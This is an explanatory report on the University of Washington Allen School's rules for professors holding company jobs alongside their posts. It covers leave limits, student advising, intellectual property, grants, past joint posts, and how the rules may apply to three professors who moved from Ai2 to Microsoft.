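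The Allen School's three-year wait between leaves is much longer than the one full-time year the university's general rule requires. But a professor on 50% leave could be away for six years out of every nine, the same proportion as the two out of every three allowed under the general rule. Someone who took only large leaves could be away for four years out of seven, which is less than the general rule permits. The exception therefore mostly allows longer unbroken leaves, apart from the 1–33% leaves, which have no fixed end. A single six-year leave is far more useful to a company than three two-year leaves with a gap after each.

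### What happens when the time runs out

A professor on a 50% leave who wants to keep that arrangement after six years can ask to permanently reduce the university appointment to as little as half-time. This would change the professor's legal position, though the working week might stay the same.

The university keeps two figures for each professor. The "roster percentage" is the share of a full-time job that the university has committed to provide, and FTE is the share that the professor is actually working in a given month. Leave lowers only the FTE, so a full-time professor on 50% leave still has a full-time job to come back to. A permanent cut lowers the roster percentage. Tenure cannot exceed the roster percentage, so a full-time professor with full tenure who permanently moves to half-time also gives up half of the tenure.

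To get it back, the professor needs a full review, a faculty vote, and the support of the director and the dean, and the position has to fit the school's budget and hiring plan. The University of Washington likewise treats any increase in the tenured share of a job as a new hire. The Allen School can refuse without giving a reason.

A permanent cut can also limit how much a professor may work after retiring. According to the UW School of Public Health, the university can rehire retired faculty for up to 40% of the roster percentage they had when they retired. Someone who retires from a half-time post could be rehired for at most 20% of a full-time job.

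Professors who want to stay on a leave of more than 50% after four years must resign their tenured or tenure-track posts. They can then seek appointment as a Distinguished Affiliate, a courtesy position for people who remain closely involved with the school. They may later ask the school to rehire them at half-time or more. This again requires a full faculty review and vote, and the school can refuse without explanation.

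Unlike a professor who leaves altogether, a Distinguished Affiliate may be able to return to a lasting faculty position without the competitive national search that the university normally requires. The school needs approval from the provost and the university's equal opportunity office to waive the search, and an affiliate has no right to the old job.

### Whether the 2022 rules still apply

The 2022 text is the latest public version found, and the school may have changed its rules since. The policy has no date, but it has a signature line for Balazinska as director, and GeekWire reports that she took office in January 2020, so the school probably wrote this version between 2020 and 2022.

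The faculty were supposed to review the exception after three years, or sooner if leaves were causing problems, and to report the outcome to the dean and provost. The review was therefore due between 2023 and 2025. The school also planned a separate assessment during the 2022–23 academic year. It does not appear to have published the results of either.

Some evidence suggests that the main limits stayed in place. In January 2024, after the planned assessment, UIDP described the exception as still in force, with annual renewal, no time limit on leaves of up to 33% and four additional years for leaves of up to 50%, which matches the 2022 text. UIDP did not describe the rules for leaves above 50%, which matter most to someone with a nearly full-time company job.

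The Faculty Code changes of June 2026 do not mention the Allen School, but they allow the provost to make exceptions to the requirement to return after two years. The school's arrangement could therefore continue, but a new provost could take a different view from the one in office when the school wrote the policy.

Dan Grossman, previously the vice director, took over Balazinska's part in these decisions when he became interim director on August 17, 2026. A university task force has also considered whether computing should stay in the College of Engineering, and GeekWire reported that the president and provost had yet to act on its recommendations. If the Allen School left the college, the dean of engineering would presumably no longer have a say in its professors' leaves.

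## Students, intellectual property and grants when a professor also works for a company

A professor can use leave to split the week between a university and a company, but a doctoral student's project or an invention is harder to divide. The University of Washington and the Allen School have separate safeguards for students, inventions and research grants. These safeguards work best when the professor's two jobs are clearly different, which they often aren't in AI.

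### The advising plan

A doctoral student usually depends on one adviser for several years. If the adviser takes a company job halfway through, the student may struggle to find another, because other professors may not work on the same topic or have money to support the project. The Allen School's leave policy therefore includes the principle that any leave must respect the school's commitments to graduate students, who also made long-term commitments when they joined.

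A professor who requests a leave of six months or more must give the school a written plan for every doctoral student and postdoctoral researcher they advise, including students they advise only temporarily. For each student, the professor states:

- the student's name and stage in the program
- how often they will meet, in what format and with whom
- how the student will be funded
- any concerns about the student's progress

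The school expects the professor to be available to meet each student every week, and suggests that an hour is enough for most. A professor who can't do this should arrange a second adviser whom the student can see weekly, such as another professor in the same research group. The school also expects prompt replies to email, ideally within 24 hours. The student and the school's director receive a copy of the plan, and the professor updates it every year.

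Every six months, the school checks with each student and adviser that the plan is working. The graduate program coordinator can recommend adding a co-adviser. Professors on leave must also hold the usual progress review with their students each May.

Weekly meetings with each student are hard to keep up during a large leave. In a 40-hour week, a professor on 80% leave has eight hours for the university. Hour-long meetings with eight students would fill that time, leaving none for the research and hiring work the school also expects. A professor with a large group would have to work extra hours or rely on second advisers for some students.

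The six-month check also depends on students being frank. A student may worry about complaining that an adviser is never around, since that adviser will later write the student's job references. The school's checklist does not describe a confidential way to complain. The strongest sanction is probably refusing to renew the professor's leave at the annual review.

Ed Lazowska told UIDP in 2024 that the school had had "no significant problems" with its joint posts, and credited the processes around them. He knows the arrangements well but is also one of their main advocates, and UIDP reported no student survey or completion figures to support his view.

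### When a student's research overlaps with the company's work

Some overlap is desirable. The Allen School argues that students gain from the company's resources too, and that company researchers can co-advise them and write papers with them. But students have to publish, and the company may want to keep its best work secret.

Under the University of Washington's *EO No. 36 Inventions, Discoveries, and Copyright*, the university should undertake research only when it can publish the results. While it considers a patent, it can delay publication for a reasonable time and withhold a thesis from the public for a limited period. A student therefore can't count on writing a thesis about company methods that must stay secret indefinitely.

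UIDP reported that the Allen School adds a second faculty adviser for students who work with a professor as part of the professor's company job. This adviser can look after the student's interests without answering to the company, but may not know enough about the company's plans to notice that a project is heading toward confidential work.

An adviser's company job can affect even a student who has no ties to the company. Suppose a student spends a year on a new way to filter training data, and the adviser knows that a team at the company tried it and failed. The adviser can't explain this without revealing confidential information, but the student could waste months of work if the adviser says nothing.

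Information can also leak from the university to the company, if a student tells the adviser about an unpublished result that would be valuable to the company. In its guide for startup founders, UW CoMotion tells professors to disclose anything developed at the university, including concepts, to CoMotion before sharing it with their company, unless it is already published. The university's *EO No. 57 Outside Professional Work Policy* prohibits professors doing outside work from transferring intellectual property in which the university may have an ownership interest. The university can enforce these rules when someone copies a file, but it can't easily tell when a professor remembers a student's idea in a company meeting.

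The surest protection is for students to work on topics well away from their adviser's company job. This is hard when the adviser is on a long leave of up to 33%, because the outside work has to fit closely with the adviser's own research.

CoMotion also requires founders who serve on a student's supervisory committee to describe their financial interests in writing to the other members if the student's research involves the startup's technology. A professor with a Microsoft salary and shares could have a similar conflict, and disclosing it would at least let the other members question advice that suited Microsoft.

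### How the university and a company divide inventions

According to CoMotion, most outside employment contracts assign inventions to the company in very broad language that can inadvertently cover university work. Under Executive Order 36, the university also has an ownership interest in an invention if any part of conceiving it or first getting it working took place during an employee's university duties or involved more than incidental use of university resources.

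Commercially valuable software counts as an invention under the order, so the university could claim the code a professor writes to train a model. Professors normally keep the copyright in their papers and books.

The university checks for possible conflicts when a professor requests approval for outside work. UIDP's *Request for Approval of Outside Professional Work for Compensation* (2021), a sample form based on the university's Form 1460, asks whether the job is likely to produce patentable inventions and whether it requires original research. If it requires research, the professor must explain why the university is not doing that research under a contract with the company. An AI researcher joining a frontier lab would almost certainly answer yes to both questions.

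A professor whose outside work is likely to involve inventions must sign the University of Washington's *UW Patent Assignment Agreement (PAA)* (2018). In it, the professor "hereby assigns" to the university every patentable invention made in the course of the university job. This wording transfers the rights at once, which is stronger than a promise to transfer them later, because the company's contract might take effect first.

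The agreement does not cover inventions made purely for the company. It also lets professors make their university inventions public instead of patenting them, if the project's lead researcher and any co-creators consent and no other agreement forbids it.

The patent agreement is between the professor and the university, so it does not bind the company. The Allen School also asks for a concurrent engagement agreement "where applicable", and considers it especially important when a company requires its employees to sign over copyright or other intellectual property. The school wants this second agreement to help determine how the professor may advise students.

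UIDP's *Joint Faculty Employment Between Companies and Universities* (2020) lists the University of Washington's arrangements with Facebook and Google as examples of joint employment. The terms of those agreements do not appear to be public, but UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021) shows how such an agreement can work. The company, the professor and the university sign the letter. The university and the company each give up any claim to what the professor creates for the other. An attachment describes the professor's position and research focus at the university.

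Suppose a professor on 50% leave invents a way to train language models with less data. Ownership would depend on how the work happened:

| How the professor developed the method | Likely owner |
|---|---|
| For the company, on its time and its computers | The company |
| For the university, on its time and its computers | The university, subject to the terms of any grant |
| Had the idea while advising a student on campus, then got it working on the company's computers | Unclear |

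In the last case, the university has a claim under Executive Order 36 because the professor had the idea during university duties. The sample letter does not clearly settle the matter, because the university gives up its claim to work done with company resources and the company gives up its claim to work done at the university. Each could argue that the other had waived its rights. The dispute would probably be about which job the professor was doing at the time.

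CoMotion recommends a contract clause in which the company agrees that the professor's obligations to the university prevail over those to the company wherever they conflict. The university obligations include reporting every invention the professor makes while employed there, "regardless of where arising." A small startup might accept this, but Microsoft would probably resist letting an employee report its unreleased AI methods to a public university, and would have good reason to prefer something like UIDP's letter.

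The student in the example may also have rights, because students at the university own their inventions by default. But students must assign an invention to the university if they made it in a university job, used research funds the university administers, or received non-public university information on a project led by a professor. A doctoral student working as a paid research assistant would therefore usually have to assign their share.

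UIDP's letter covers only what the professor creates, so the university would not give up the student's share. The company could then have clear rights to only part of the method. Executive Order 57 also instructs supervisors to pay special attention to protecting students' intellectual property when they consider a professor's request for a deeper role in a company.

UIDP (2020) lists the ability to publish separately from ownership among the points for a joint-employment agreement, along with rights to data and freedom of information. Freedom of information matters because the University of Washington is a public institution, so a company could find it harder to keep its documents private if a professor stores them in a university account.

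In 2024, UIDP reported that questions about conflict of commitment came up more often at the Allen School than questions about intellectual property. The companies it named were Google Cloud, Meta and Nvidia. But intellectual property may cause more trouble for professors who help build a company's most advanced models, because a single training method can be worth a lot to competitors.

### OMAI and Hajishirzi's role

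A research grant comes with the funder's own conditions. The clearest example among the three professors is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a $152 million project on which Hajishirzi was a co-principal investigator. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The NSF notes in its award abstract that the best-performing language models are proprietary. OMAI is supposed to give scientists a fully open alternative.

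NSF's *Governing Cooperative Agreement*, which runs from August 2025 to July 2030, names Ai2 as the recipient and Noah Smith as the principal investigator, who has overall responsibility for the research. Ai2 leads the project, and researchers at four universities also take part. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Researcher Joins $152M Project to Advance AI for Scientific Research* describes a sub-award of more than $500,000 for one of them, Samuel Carton, who will gather scientists' feedback on the new models and study how AI can help discover materials.

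When Ai2 announced the project, it listed Hajishirzi as the co-principal investigator for the University of Washington. Her role was therefore tied to her faculty post, and leaving Ai2 would not automatically end it.

Ai2 still listed her as a co-principal investigator on the OMAI website in late April 2026, about a month after GeekWire reported her move to Microsoft. This is some evidence that she had kept the role, but it is not conclusive, because Ai2 may not have updated the page. GeekWire's May report on the departures did not mention any change to her part in OMAI.

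Federal grant rules mainly address whether an investigator will still do the work, and they do not automatically remove one who takes a company job. The institution that holds an NSF award generally needs the agency's approval to replace a principal or co-principal investigator. It also needs approval if one of them will be away from the project for more than three months or will cut their time on it by at least 25%.

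For example, the institution would need approval if a company job cut an investigator's commitment to a project from 20 days a year to 10, but not if it cut it to 18. Ai2 holds the OMAI award, so it would have to ask NSF for approval if Hajishirzi's time on the project fell by enough to require it.

Under the University of Washington's *GIM 40*, intellectual property that employees create in a sponsored project, such as one funded by a grant, is a state asset. So a professor working on OMAI could not take the university's unreleased code to Microsoft. Once the project published the code, Microsoft could use it on the same terms as everyone else.

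OMAI's openness makes a joint post less risky than it would be on a secret project, because most of what a professor could leak will eventually become public. But a co-principal investigator would still see results early and could influence what the project worked on. Someone employed by Microsoft might, even unintentionally, steer the project away from areas where it would compete with Microsoft's products.

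The chair and dean certify on Form 1460 that a professor's outside work does not overlap with the professor's grants. This would be hard for them to judge if the professor trains language models in both jobs. They could separate the jobs by task, such as scientific evaluation on the grant and post-training at the company, but techniques from one could still be useful in the other.

A company job can also restrict which research agreements a professor may negotiate. CoMotion tells founders to stay out of negotiations over university agreements for research involving their company or its direct competitors. If the university applied the same rule to a professor at Microsoft, a colleague would have to negotiate the professor's research contracts with Google or Amazon.

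### Open releases at Ai2 and Microsoft

At Ai2, the three professors worked on fully open models, which are released with their training data and code. Researchers can use the data to check whether a model answered a question correctly because that question was in its training data. They can also use the data and code to change one step of the training and measure the effect. Without these materials, they can usually study only how a finished model behaves.

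Microsoft has published some technical information since the three joined. On October 15, 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) posted a long article about pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. Microsoft announced a model called MAI-Base-2 the same day. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them, about 3%, at a time, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage.

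These figures give outside researchers a sense of how Microsoft designed the model, but not enough information to rebuild it or identify its training data. According to the same report, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took only a quarter of the computing power to train. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using confidential information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

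Microsoft has commercial reasons to be less open than Ai2. In an interview with Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, Farhadi described the company's long-term mission as self-sufficiency, and publishing everything would let competitors copy the methods that Microsoft is paying to develop. Ai2's purpose is different. In Ai2's announcement that OMAI's computing cluster was running, Smith said that access to advanced AI was "increasingly concentrated among a small number of companies" and that the project aimed to speed up a "truly open technology ecosystem".

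The professors can still do open research at the university, and Ai2's models make this easier. A doctoral student could use OLMo or Molmo to study how training data affects a model's behavior and publish the results without needing Microsoft's permission or data. However, these models are smaller than Microsoft's largest ones, and some of the adviser's most recent experience would be confidential.

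## How earlier joint posts at the Allen School worked out

In January 2024, 19 of the Allen School's 75 tenure-track professors had joint posts. Some of these posts helped companies build research labs in Seattle and brought in money for students. But in 2022 the school described faculty leave as the biggest problem for its graduate students over the previous decade.

### How common joint posts became

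The count comes from UIDP, which wrote at the time that the school's approach had an eight-year track record. So the school was probably using some form of its leave exception by about 2016, several years before it wrote the version in its self-study.

In 2022 the Allen School listed six employers of professors with joint posts: Ai2, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Nvidia. Microsoft was not on the list, although the school called the company its closest partner and had 31 affiliate professors there. The affiliates were presumably Microsoft employees with courtesy titles at the university, a much looser tie than a joint post.

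Farhadi was probably one of the Apple cases. The school listed him as a full professor in September 2022, so he kept the title while at Apple, but the listing does not show how much of his time went to the university.

The figure of 19 is also a poor measure of how much work the school lost, because UIDP did not give the percentage of leave each professor took. If all 19 had been on 33% leave, the school would have lost the equivalent of about six full-time professors (19 × 0.33). At 80% leave, it would have lost about 15.

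According to the school, the leaves were especially common in AI, machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision and robotics. The chance that a doctoral student in one of these fields had an adviser with a second job was therefore higher than the average of one in four.

No later count appears to be public, and the number may well have changed. According to GeekWire's *UW’s Allen School names Dan Grossman interim director*, many of the professors hired in the early 2020s have completed the school's three-year wait since the count, and others have retired or left.

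### Dieter Fox at Nvidia

The school's best-documented example is Dieter Fox, a robotics researcher who joined the university in 2000. According to GeekWire's *Nvidia leader UW prof Dieter Fox joins Allen Institute for AI*, he briefly ran an Intel research lab in Seattle while working at the university. In 2017 he met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a computer vision conference in Honolulu.

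Huang wanted Fox to set up a robotics lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Allen School wrote in its self-study. After some negotiation, Nvidia opened the lab in Seattle instead, near the university campus, and Fox kept his professorship. The plan had three stages:

1. Fox would take 80% leave for two years.
2. He would then take 50% leave for several more years.
3. Finally, he would go down to one day a week of consulting for Nvidia, which full-time professors can do without taking leave.

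In 2022 Fox was in his third year of 50% leave and could take one more under the school's six-year limit. The lab had 20 researchers with doctorates. The school considered the arrangement a success for Nvidia, the university and Seattle. It reported that the main difficulty was conflict of commitment, meaning the two jobs competed for Fox's time, and that intellectual property and conflicts of interest had not been obstacles.

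The first two stages seem to have gone as planned, but it is less clear whether the third happened. Fox's last permitted year of 50% leave would have ended in 2023 or 2024, depending on which academic year the school was counting. He left Nvidia in July 2025, and GeekWire reported then that a colleague, Yash Narang, would take over the Seattle lab. So Fox appears to have kept running the lab for at least a year after he reached the limit.

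Under Executive Order 57, full-time professors should not normally hold management positions in a company, so running a lab does not fit well with consulting one day a week. GeekWire did not report Fox's leave status. He may have moved to a leave of 33% or less, which has no fixed end, permanently reduced his university appointment, or obtained a special exception.

Fox also did not go back to working mainly for the university. He left Nvidia to start a robotics team at Ai2, and GeekWire reported that he would continue to teach as an Allen School professor. Ai2's job advertisement for a *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics*, which was live in December 2026, still listed him as head of that team, which had plans for 2027. He has therefore led research groups outside the university more or less continuously since 2017.

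The 2022 rules required three academic years between the end of his permitted 50% leave and the start of a new six-year allowance. He moved to Ai2 after at most two, so he could not have started a new allowance there. If those rules still applied, his Ai2 job would have needed one of the same solutions as his last years at Nvidia.

The arrangement worked for Nvidia. Seattle got the lab, though Huang had first wanted it in California, and the lab has continued since its founder left. In 2026 Nvidia still had a web page for it that listed Narang as a member, although the page also still listed Fox.

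The result for the university is harder to judge. It kept Fox, a prominent roboticist who might otherwise have moved to the Bay Area, on its faculty. His current work may also be more useful to other academics than his work at Nvidia was, because Ai2 plans to share its robotics simulations and datasets openly. But the school said his absence would be temporary, and nine years later he still has a major job elsewhere.

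### Luke Zettlemoyer at Meta and Siddhartha Srinivasa at Amazon

The school gave two more, much briefer examples in 2022. Luke Zettlemoyer, who works on natural language processing, led a new AI research lab for Facebook, now Meta. According to the Allen School, this made it possible to set up the Meta AI Mentoring Program, which funds some of the school's students, who can spend a year or two with advisers from both Meta and the university. The school hoped to extend the program to other departments.

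The roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa became Amazon's director of robotics AI. The school said this enabled it to establish the UW Amazon Science Hub, a research center at the university.

The mentoring program is the most direct benefit to students in any of the three cases, since it gives them money and a second adviser. However, the school did not state how many students took part or how much Meta paid. The companies might also have funded something similar without employing a professor, since hiring the school's graduates gives them another reason to stay close to it. At least 59 of the 2020–21 graduates went to Amazon, and 23 to Facebook.

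Zettlemoyer and Srinivasa were both still full professors in September 2022, when the school's account ends. It does not show whether either later reached a time limit or what they chose to do. In 2024 UIDP still named Meta as an employer of joint faculty. It did not name Amazon, but it was only giving examples.

### Whether the leaves kept professors at the school

The school had argued that without longer leaves, some of its best professors would quit for industry. Its list of departures offers a rough test. In the five years up to 2022, according to the Allen School, seven tenure-track professors left for reasons other than retirement:

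| Destination | Number |
|---|---|
| Other universities (Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley) | 4 |
| Startups | 2 |
| Another University of Washington department | 1 |

None of the seven resigned to join an established technology company, as one would expect if professors could work at Google or Nvidia without giving up their posts. But seven is a small number, and the school gave no comparable figures from before the exception. Another five professors retired, and some of them may have joined companies afterward.

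Alex Ratner, one of the two who left for startups, had been hired as an assistant professor in 2019. Assistant professors cannot take more than 33% leave for longer than two years, so the exception would not have let him run a company for long while keeping his post. The exception probably helps retain senior professors more than junior ones.

### What happened to students

In its self-study, the Allen School twice acknowledged that the arrangement caused "stresses and strains" before concluding that it was a net win. It was more critical in a later passage about its graduate program, writing that the "greatest issue that has affected graduate student success" over the previous decade was the large number of professors on part-time or full-time leave at companies and startups.

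As a result, some students had received too little advising, postdoctoral researchers had sometimes received too little attention, and professors had occasionally had conflicts of interest with the students they advised. These problems go beyond the one the school admitted in its discussion of industry ties, where it said it was struggling to keep professors on partial leave involved in its wider work.

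This is hard to reconcile with Ed Lazowska's assurance to UIDP that there had been no significant problems. Lazowska was an associate director of the school at the time of the self-study. He may have been thinking only of joint posts, whereas the school's criticism also covered full-time leaves and startups. The safeguards for students may also have improved matters by 2024, but he was speaking about the whole history of the arrangement.

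The self-study is the better evidence on this point because the school was admitting a weakness to reviewers who were about to judge it, while Lazowska was recommending joint posts to other universities and companies.

The school has data that could help settle the question. A university research center surveyed its students in 2019 and found that the vast majority of doctoral students felt their advisers supported them. The doctoral students also ran a yearly "happiness" survey from 2014 to 2020, with questions about advising. Because that survey began before the leave exception, it might show whether students became less satisfied as more professors took leave.

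The school makes its survey results available internally but published only a short summary, which does not separate students whose advisers were on leave from the rest. Overall satisfaction could be high even if there were a problem among those students. For example, if a quarter of students had an adviser on leave, a third of that group were unhappy with the advising, and everyone else was satisfied, about 92% of all students would still be satisfied.

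The school also asked students who changed advisers why they had switched. Few answered, none identified a problem, and the school dropped the questions. It reported that the median doctoral student took 6.25 years to finish, but it did not compare students of professors on leave with other students.

### The 2022 outside review and the school's reply

Kurose and colleagues visited the school on October 24 and 25, 2022, and met professors, students, staff and university leaders. They were enthusiastic about the school overall and recommended that its next review be in ten years.

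They discussed partial leave in an appendix, not in their four main recommendations, when answering the school's question about how to achieve "even greater synergy" with Seattle's technology industry. They warned against having all or most of the faculty on partial leave, and urged the school to keep its expectations high for student mentoring and involvement in the department.

"All or most" is a very high threshold. If half of the professors in natural language processing were away, students in that field could have serious trouble finding an adviser, even if every theorist at the school worked full-time.

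The review also contains the closest thing to a public account from students. Doctoral students described a very positive climate, but some told the reviewers that bad advisers faced few consequences and that the school did too little to protect those advisers' future students. The reviewers did not connect these complaints to faculty leave. Faculty mostly said they felt well supported, and the reviewers reported no complaints from them about absent colleagues.

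In the school's reply, Balazinska wrote that very few advisers were problematic, that the school was raising such cases in annual reviews, and that the reviewers' suggestion of training was good.

In discussing leave, she cited the school's written rules and annual review, thanked the university for its latitude "as we experiment to learn how to manage these relationships," and wrote that the competitive advantage would be enormous if the school got this right. She was more tentative than the self-study, which found a net win.

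Nancy Allbritton, the dean of engineering, sent her own response in January 2023. The school's policy requires the dean to approve every extended leave, but Allbritton did not mention such leaves. She wrote mainly about the reviewers' suggestion that the school might have more independence from her college, which she opposed.

Most of the evidence on how joint posts have worked comes from people with a stake in them. The school wrote the self-study, and UIDP, which has the university as a member, relied on Lazowska. The outside review was only partly external, since two of the four reviewers, including the chair, were University of Washington professors. The other two came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Princeton. Under the reviewers' timetable, the next full review is due in about 2032.

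The question of the school's independence has moved faster. In *‘Difficult relationship’*, Bishop (2026) reported in October that a university task force had recommended taking the Allen School out of the College of Engineering. University leaders plan to decide in spring 2027 whether to make the change, which could end the dean's role in approving leaves.

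## What the rules imply for Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna

Ali Farhadi's professorship has been half-time since the 2023–24 academic year. The Allen School's list of faculty arrivals and departures shows that he went "to 50%" that year because of his long-term work for Ai2. It shows no such change for Hajishirzi or Krishna, so both probably still had full-time posts when they went to Microsoft.

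The terms each professor agreed with the university do not appear to be public, so any account of how the leave rules apply to them is an inference from the school's 2022 text, which the school may have changed since. Nothing in the public record suggests that any of the three has broken the rules.

### Rank and recent teaching

Farhadi is a full professor. He was an associate professor in 2019, according to the Illinois CS alumni award page *Ali Farhadi*, and had been promoted by 2022.

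Hajishirzi joined the full-time faculty in July 2018 after working as a research professor in electrical engineering at the same university (Allen School, 2018). According to Wikipedia's *Hanna Hajishirzi*, she became an associate professor in 2022 and a full professor in 2025. Consistent with those dates, GeekWire called her an associate professor in a December 2024 profile.

Krishna started as an assistant professor in September 2022 and probably still holds that rank, since no public sign of a promotion has turned up.

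All three taught while they worked for Ai2. In 2024–25 the Allen School scheduled Krishna for two courses and the other two for one each. In 2025–26 it scheduled all three for one each, and Krishna also taught *CSED 502*, a University of Washington evening certificate course. The school's tentative schedule for 2026–27 has two courses for Krishna and does not list Farhadi or Hajishirzi.

| Professor | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 (tentative) |
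|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadi | Deep Learning | Deep Learning | None listed |
| Hajishirzi | Graduate special-topics course | Artificial Intelligence, for part-time master's students | None listed |
| Krishna | Computer Vision; Deep Learning | Deep Learning; certificate course | Deep Learning; certificate course |

The schedules are only a rough guide to leave. A professor can be missing because of a sabbatical, and the 2025–26 schedule did not list Krishna's certificate course. But it would be a coincidence if two professors who had just joined Microsoft both dropped off the schedule for unrelated reasons.

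### Farhadi

The school's staffing totals suggest a permanent cut in Farhadi's appointment, though his entry could in principle describe a temporary 50% leave. The school had 77 full-time equivalents on the tenure track in 2022–23. Over the following year it gained three professors, lost two and moved four, including Farhadi, to half-time. The result, 77 + 3 − 2 − (4 × 0.5) = 76, matches the total the school gives for 2023–24.

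The school does not seem to subtract people who are only on leave. For example, Dieter Fox's leaves for Nvidia from 2017 do not appear in the list, but his move to half-time in 2023–24 does. The totals for the next two years add up if Farhadi stayed at half-time, and the school records no return to full-time.

He was one of five professors who went half-time between 2020–21 and 2023–24 because of long-term work elsewhere. Two of the others worked for Google, Fox for Nvidia, and Siddhartha Srinivasa for Amazon and the self-driving car company Cruise. Half-time posts therefore seem common at the school when a professor's second job lasts many years.

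The date of Farhadi's cut also fits the leave limits. Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020, so a leave to work there could have started in the 2019–20 or 2020–21 academic year. If he had then stayed on leave from a full-time post, March 2026 would have fallen in his seventh or sixth year of leave. Whether he could still have been on leave would have depended on its size:

| Size of leave | Limit reached, if leave began in 2019–20 | Limit reached, if leave began in 2020–21 |
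|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| 34–50% | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| More than 50% | June 2023 | June 2024 |

Running machine learning work at Apple sounds like much more than half a job. If Farhadi was on a large leave from early 2020, his four years would have ended in June 2023, a month before he took over at Ai2 and just before the school cut his post. But the count may have started earlier, because in 2019, according to Illinois CS, he was already leading a team at Ai2 and had an executive title at Xnor.ai. Six years of 50% leave from autumn 2017 would also have ended in June 2023. Or he may have asked for a half-time post before he reached any limit.

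Farhadi was able to combine some teaching with running Ai2. In autumn 2023, a few months after he became its chief executive, he was an instructor on a University of Washington deep learning course, *CSE 493G1/599G1*. He was listed for the same course in winter 2026, the quarter in which he left Ai2. According to the university, the course met twice a week and he held office hours for one hour on Thursdays.

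A half-time post is probably still too large to go with a full-time job at Microsoft. It leaves about 182 days a year for outside work, 48 fewer than a full-time company job takes. Four arrangements could explain how he does both:

- **The half-time post with no leave.** This works only if Microsoft expects less than a normal full-time year, which would be unusual for a corporate vice president. He would also normally teach something.
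- **The half-time post with further leave.** This fits both the Microsoft job and his absence from the 2026–27 schedule, and it is the most likely of the four.
- **Affiliate status.** He would have had to resign his professorship, but GeekWire still described him as a professor in August 2026. He is also missing from the Allen School's *Affiliate Faculty* page. That is weak evidence on its own, because Ras Bodik and Xi Wang are missing too, and the school records that both became affiliates.
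- **An individual exception.** The provost might have approved terms that match none of the published options.

A small leave from a full-time post, which would otherwise be an obvious possibility, does not fit the school's record of a half-time one.

The 2022 rules do not cover further leave from a post that the school has already cut to half-time. To fit in a full-time company job, Farhadi would have to go down to about a fifth of a full-time university job. This would be a 30% leave if the school measures it against a full-time job, or a 60% leave if it measures it against his half-time post. A 30% leave has no fixed end, but a 60% leave is limited to four years, which he may have used up already.

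The rule that the leave count resets after three years at 100% is also hard to apply to him, because someone with a half-time post can work at 100% only if that means 100% of the post.

The university's general rule is easier to apply because it is based on a professor's own appointment level, which for Farhadi is half-time. If he took no leave in his last year at Ai2 and went on leave in spring 2026, his six quarters would last until the end of winter quarter 2028. After that, he would need an exception from the school or the provost.

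### Hajishirzi

Hajishirzi meets the rank and service requirements for any of the school's leaves, but it is unclear how many years of leave she had already used at Ai2.

Work at Ai2 seems to count, even though Ai2 is a nonprofit. The school cited work there as the reason for Farhadi's half-time post and for the 2020–21 retirement of Oren Etzioni, Ai2's first chief executive.

According to Wikipedia, Hajishirzi became a fellow at Ai2 in 2018 and a senior director in 2021. She was an assistant professor until 2022, so until then the published rules would have limited her to two years on leave of more than 33%. From 2022 she could have taken more.

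Her position in 2026 depends on what she did in those years:

- **No leave.** If she fitted Ai2 into the outside days that full-time professors get, she would have a fresh count. From autumn 2026 she could take a leave of up to 50% until June 2032, or a larger one until June 2030.
- **Leave of 34–50% since autumn 2022.** She would have used four years by June 2026. A 50% leave could last until June 2028, but she would have no time left for a larger one.
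- **Leave of up to 33% since autumn 2021.** She would have been on leave for five years by June 2026. The school sets no limit on leaves of this size, and does not make clear whether those years count against the limits for bigger ones. If they do, a 50% leave would have to end in June 2027, and a leave of more than 50% would need an exception.

The first is hard to believe, because 104 outside days a year would have been very little for a senior director who co-led OLMo.

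Hajishirzi's teaching suggests that she is on a 50% leave. The school expects two courses a year from someone on a long 33% leave, and she was scheduled for only one in both 2024–25 and 2025–26. A professor on 50% leave teaches one course a year after buying out the half-course. But professors can also use grant money to reduce their teaching. Her named professorship suggests a 33% leave instead, since professors on a leave of 34% or more have lower priority for these positions.

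If Hajishirzi now works full-time at Microsoft, she needs a leave of well over 50%, which would fit with her having no courses in 2026–27. The published rules would clearly allow that leave only in the first case. Otherwise she would probably need an individual exception, or a cut to half-time like Farhadi's plus some leave.

### Krishna

Krishna was still teaching after the news of his move. *Lecture 1* (Krishna, Ma and Pratt, 2026) opened that spring's deep learning course eight days after GeekWire reported the move. All three names are on the slides, so he may have shared the lectures. He may also not have started at Microsoft yet.

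Krishna's two courses for 2026–27 are the best clue to his arrangement. They match a long leave of up to 33%, although the school may not count the certificate course toward its normal load. A 33% leave would give him about 129 weekdays a year for Microsoft, a little over half of a full-time job, including the whole summer. So if the schedule holds, either he is part-time at Microsoft or he is doing more for the university than his leave would require.

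Assistant professors cannot take extended leaves of 34% or more, so Krishna could take a leave of that size for only two years. If he went on a 50% or 80% leave in autumn 2026, he would have until June 2028 to be promoted, cut the leave to 33% or return full-time. Otherwise he would have to give up the university post.

Tenure could force the decision sooner. Krishna's sixth year, when he would usually come up for tenure, is 2027–28, and he generally could not take optional unpaid leave that year. The result is odd:

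- A 50% leave in 2026–27 would not delay the review, so he would normally have to be back without leave in 2027–28.
- A 51% leave for the whole of 2026–27 would delay the review by a year. He could then stay on leave through 2027–28 as well.
- Two full years at 51% or more would delay the review until 2029–30.

Krishna therefore has a reason to take either a very small leave or a large one. But a large leave is risky, because he would have to build a case for tenure while doing most of his work at a company that may not let him publish it. He could avoid some of these problems by coming up for tenure early.

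The school normally requires three years of full-time service before a leave. Krishna completed three years in September 2025, if all of them count as full-time. But an undated Ai2 staff page already lists him as a research scientist, and the page is probably from 2023 or 2024, because it includes a colleague who left Meta in 2023. If he was on partial leave for that job, he may not have had three full-time years when he joined Microsoft, and would then have needed an exception.

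### What each size of leave would allow

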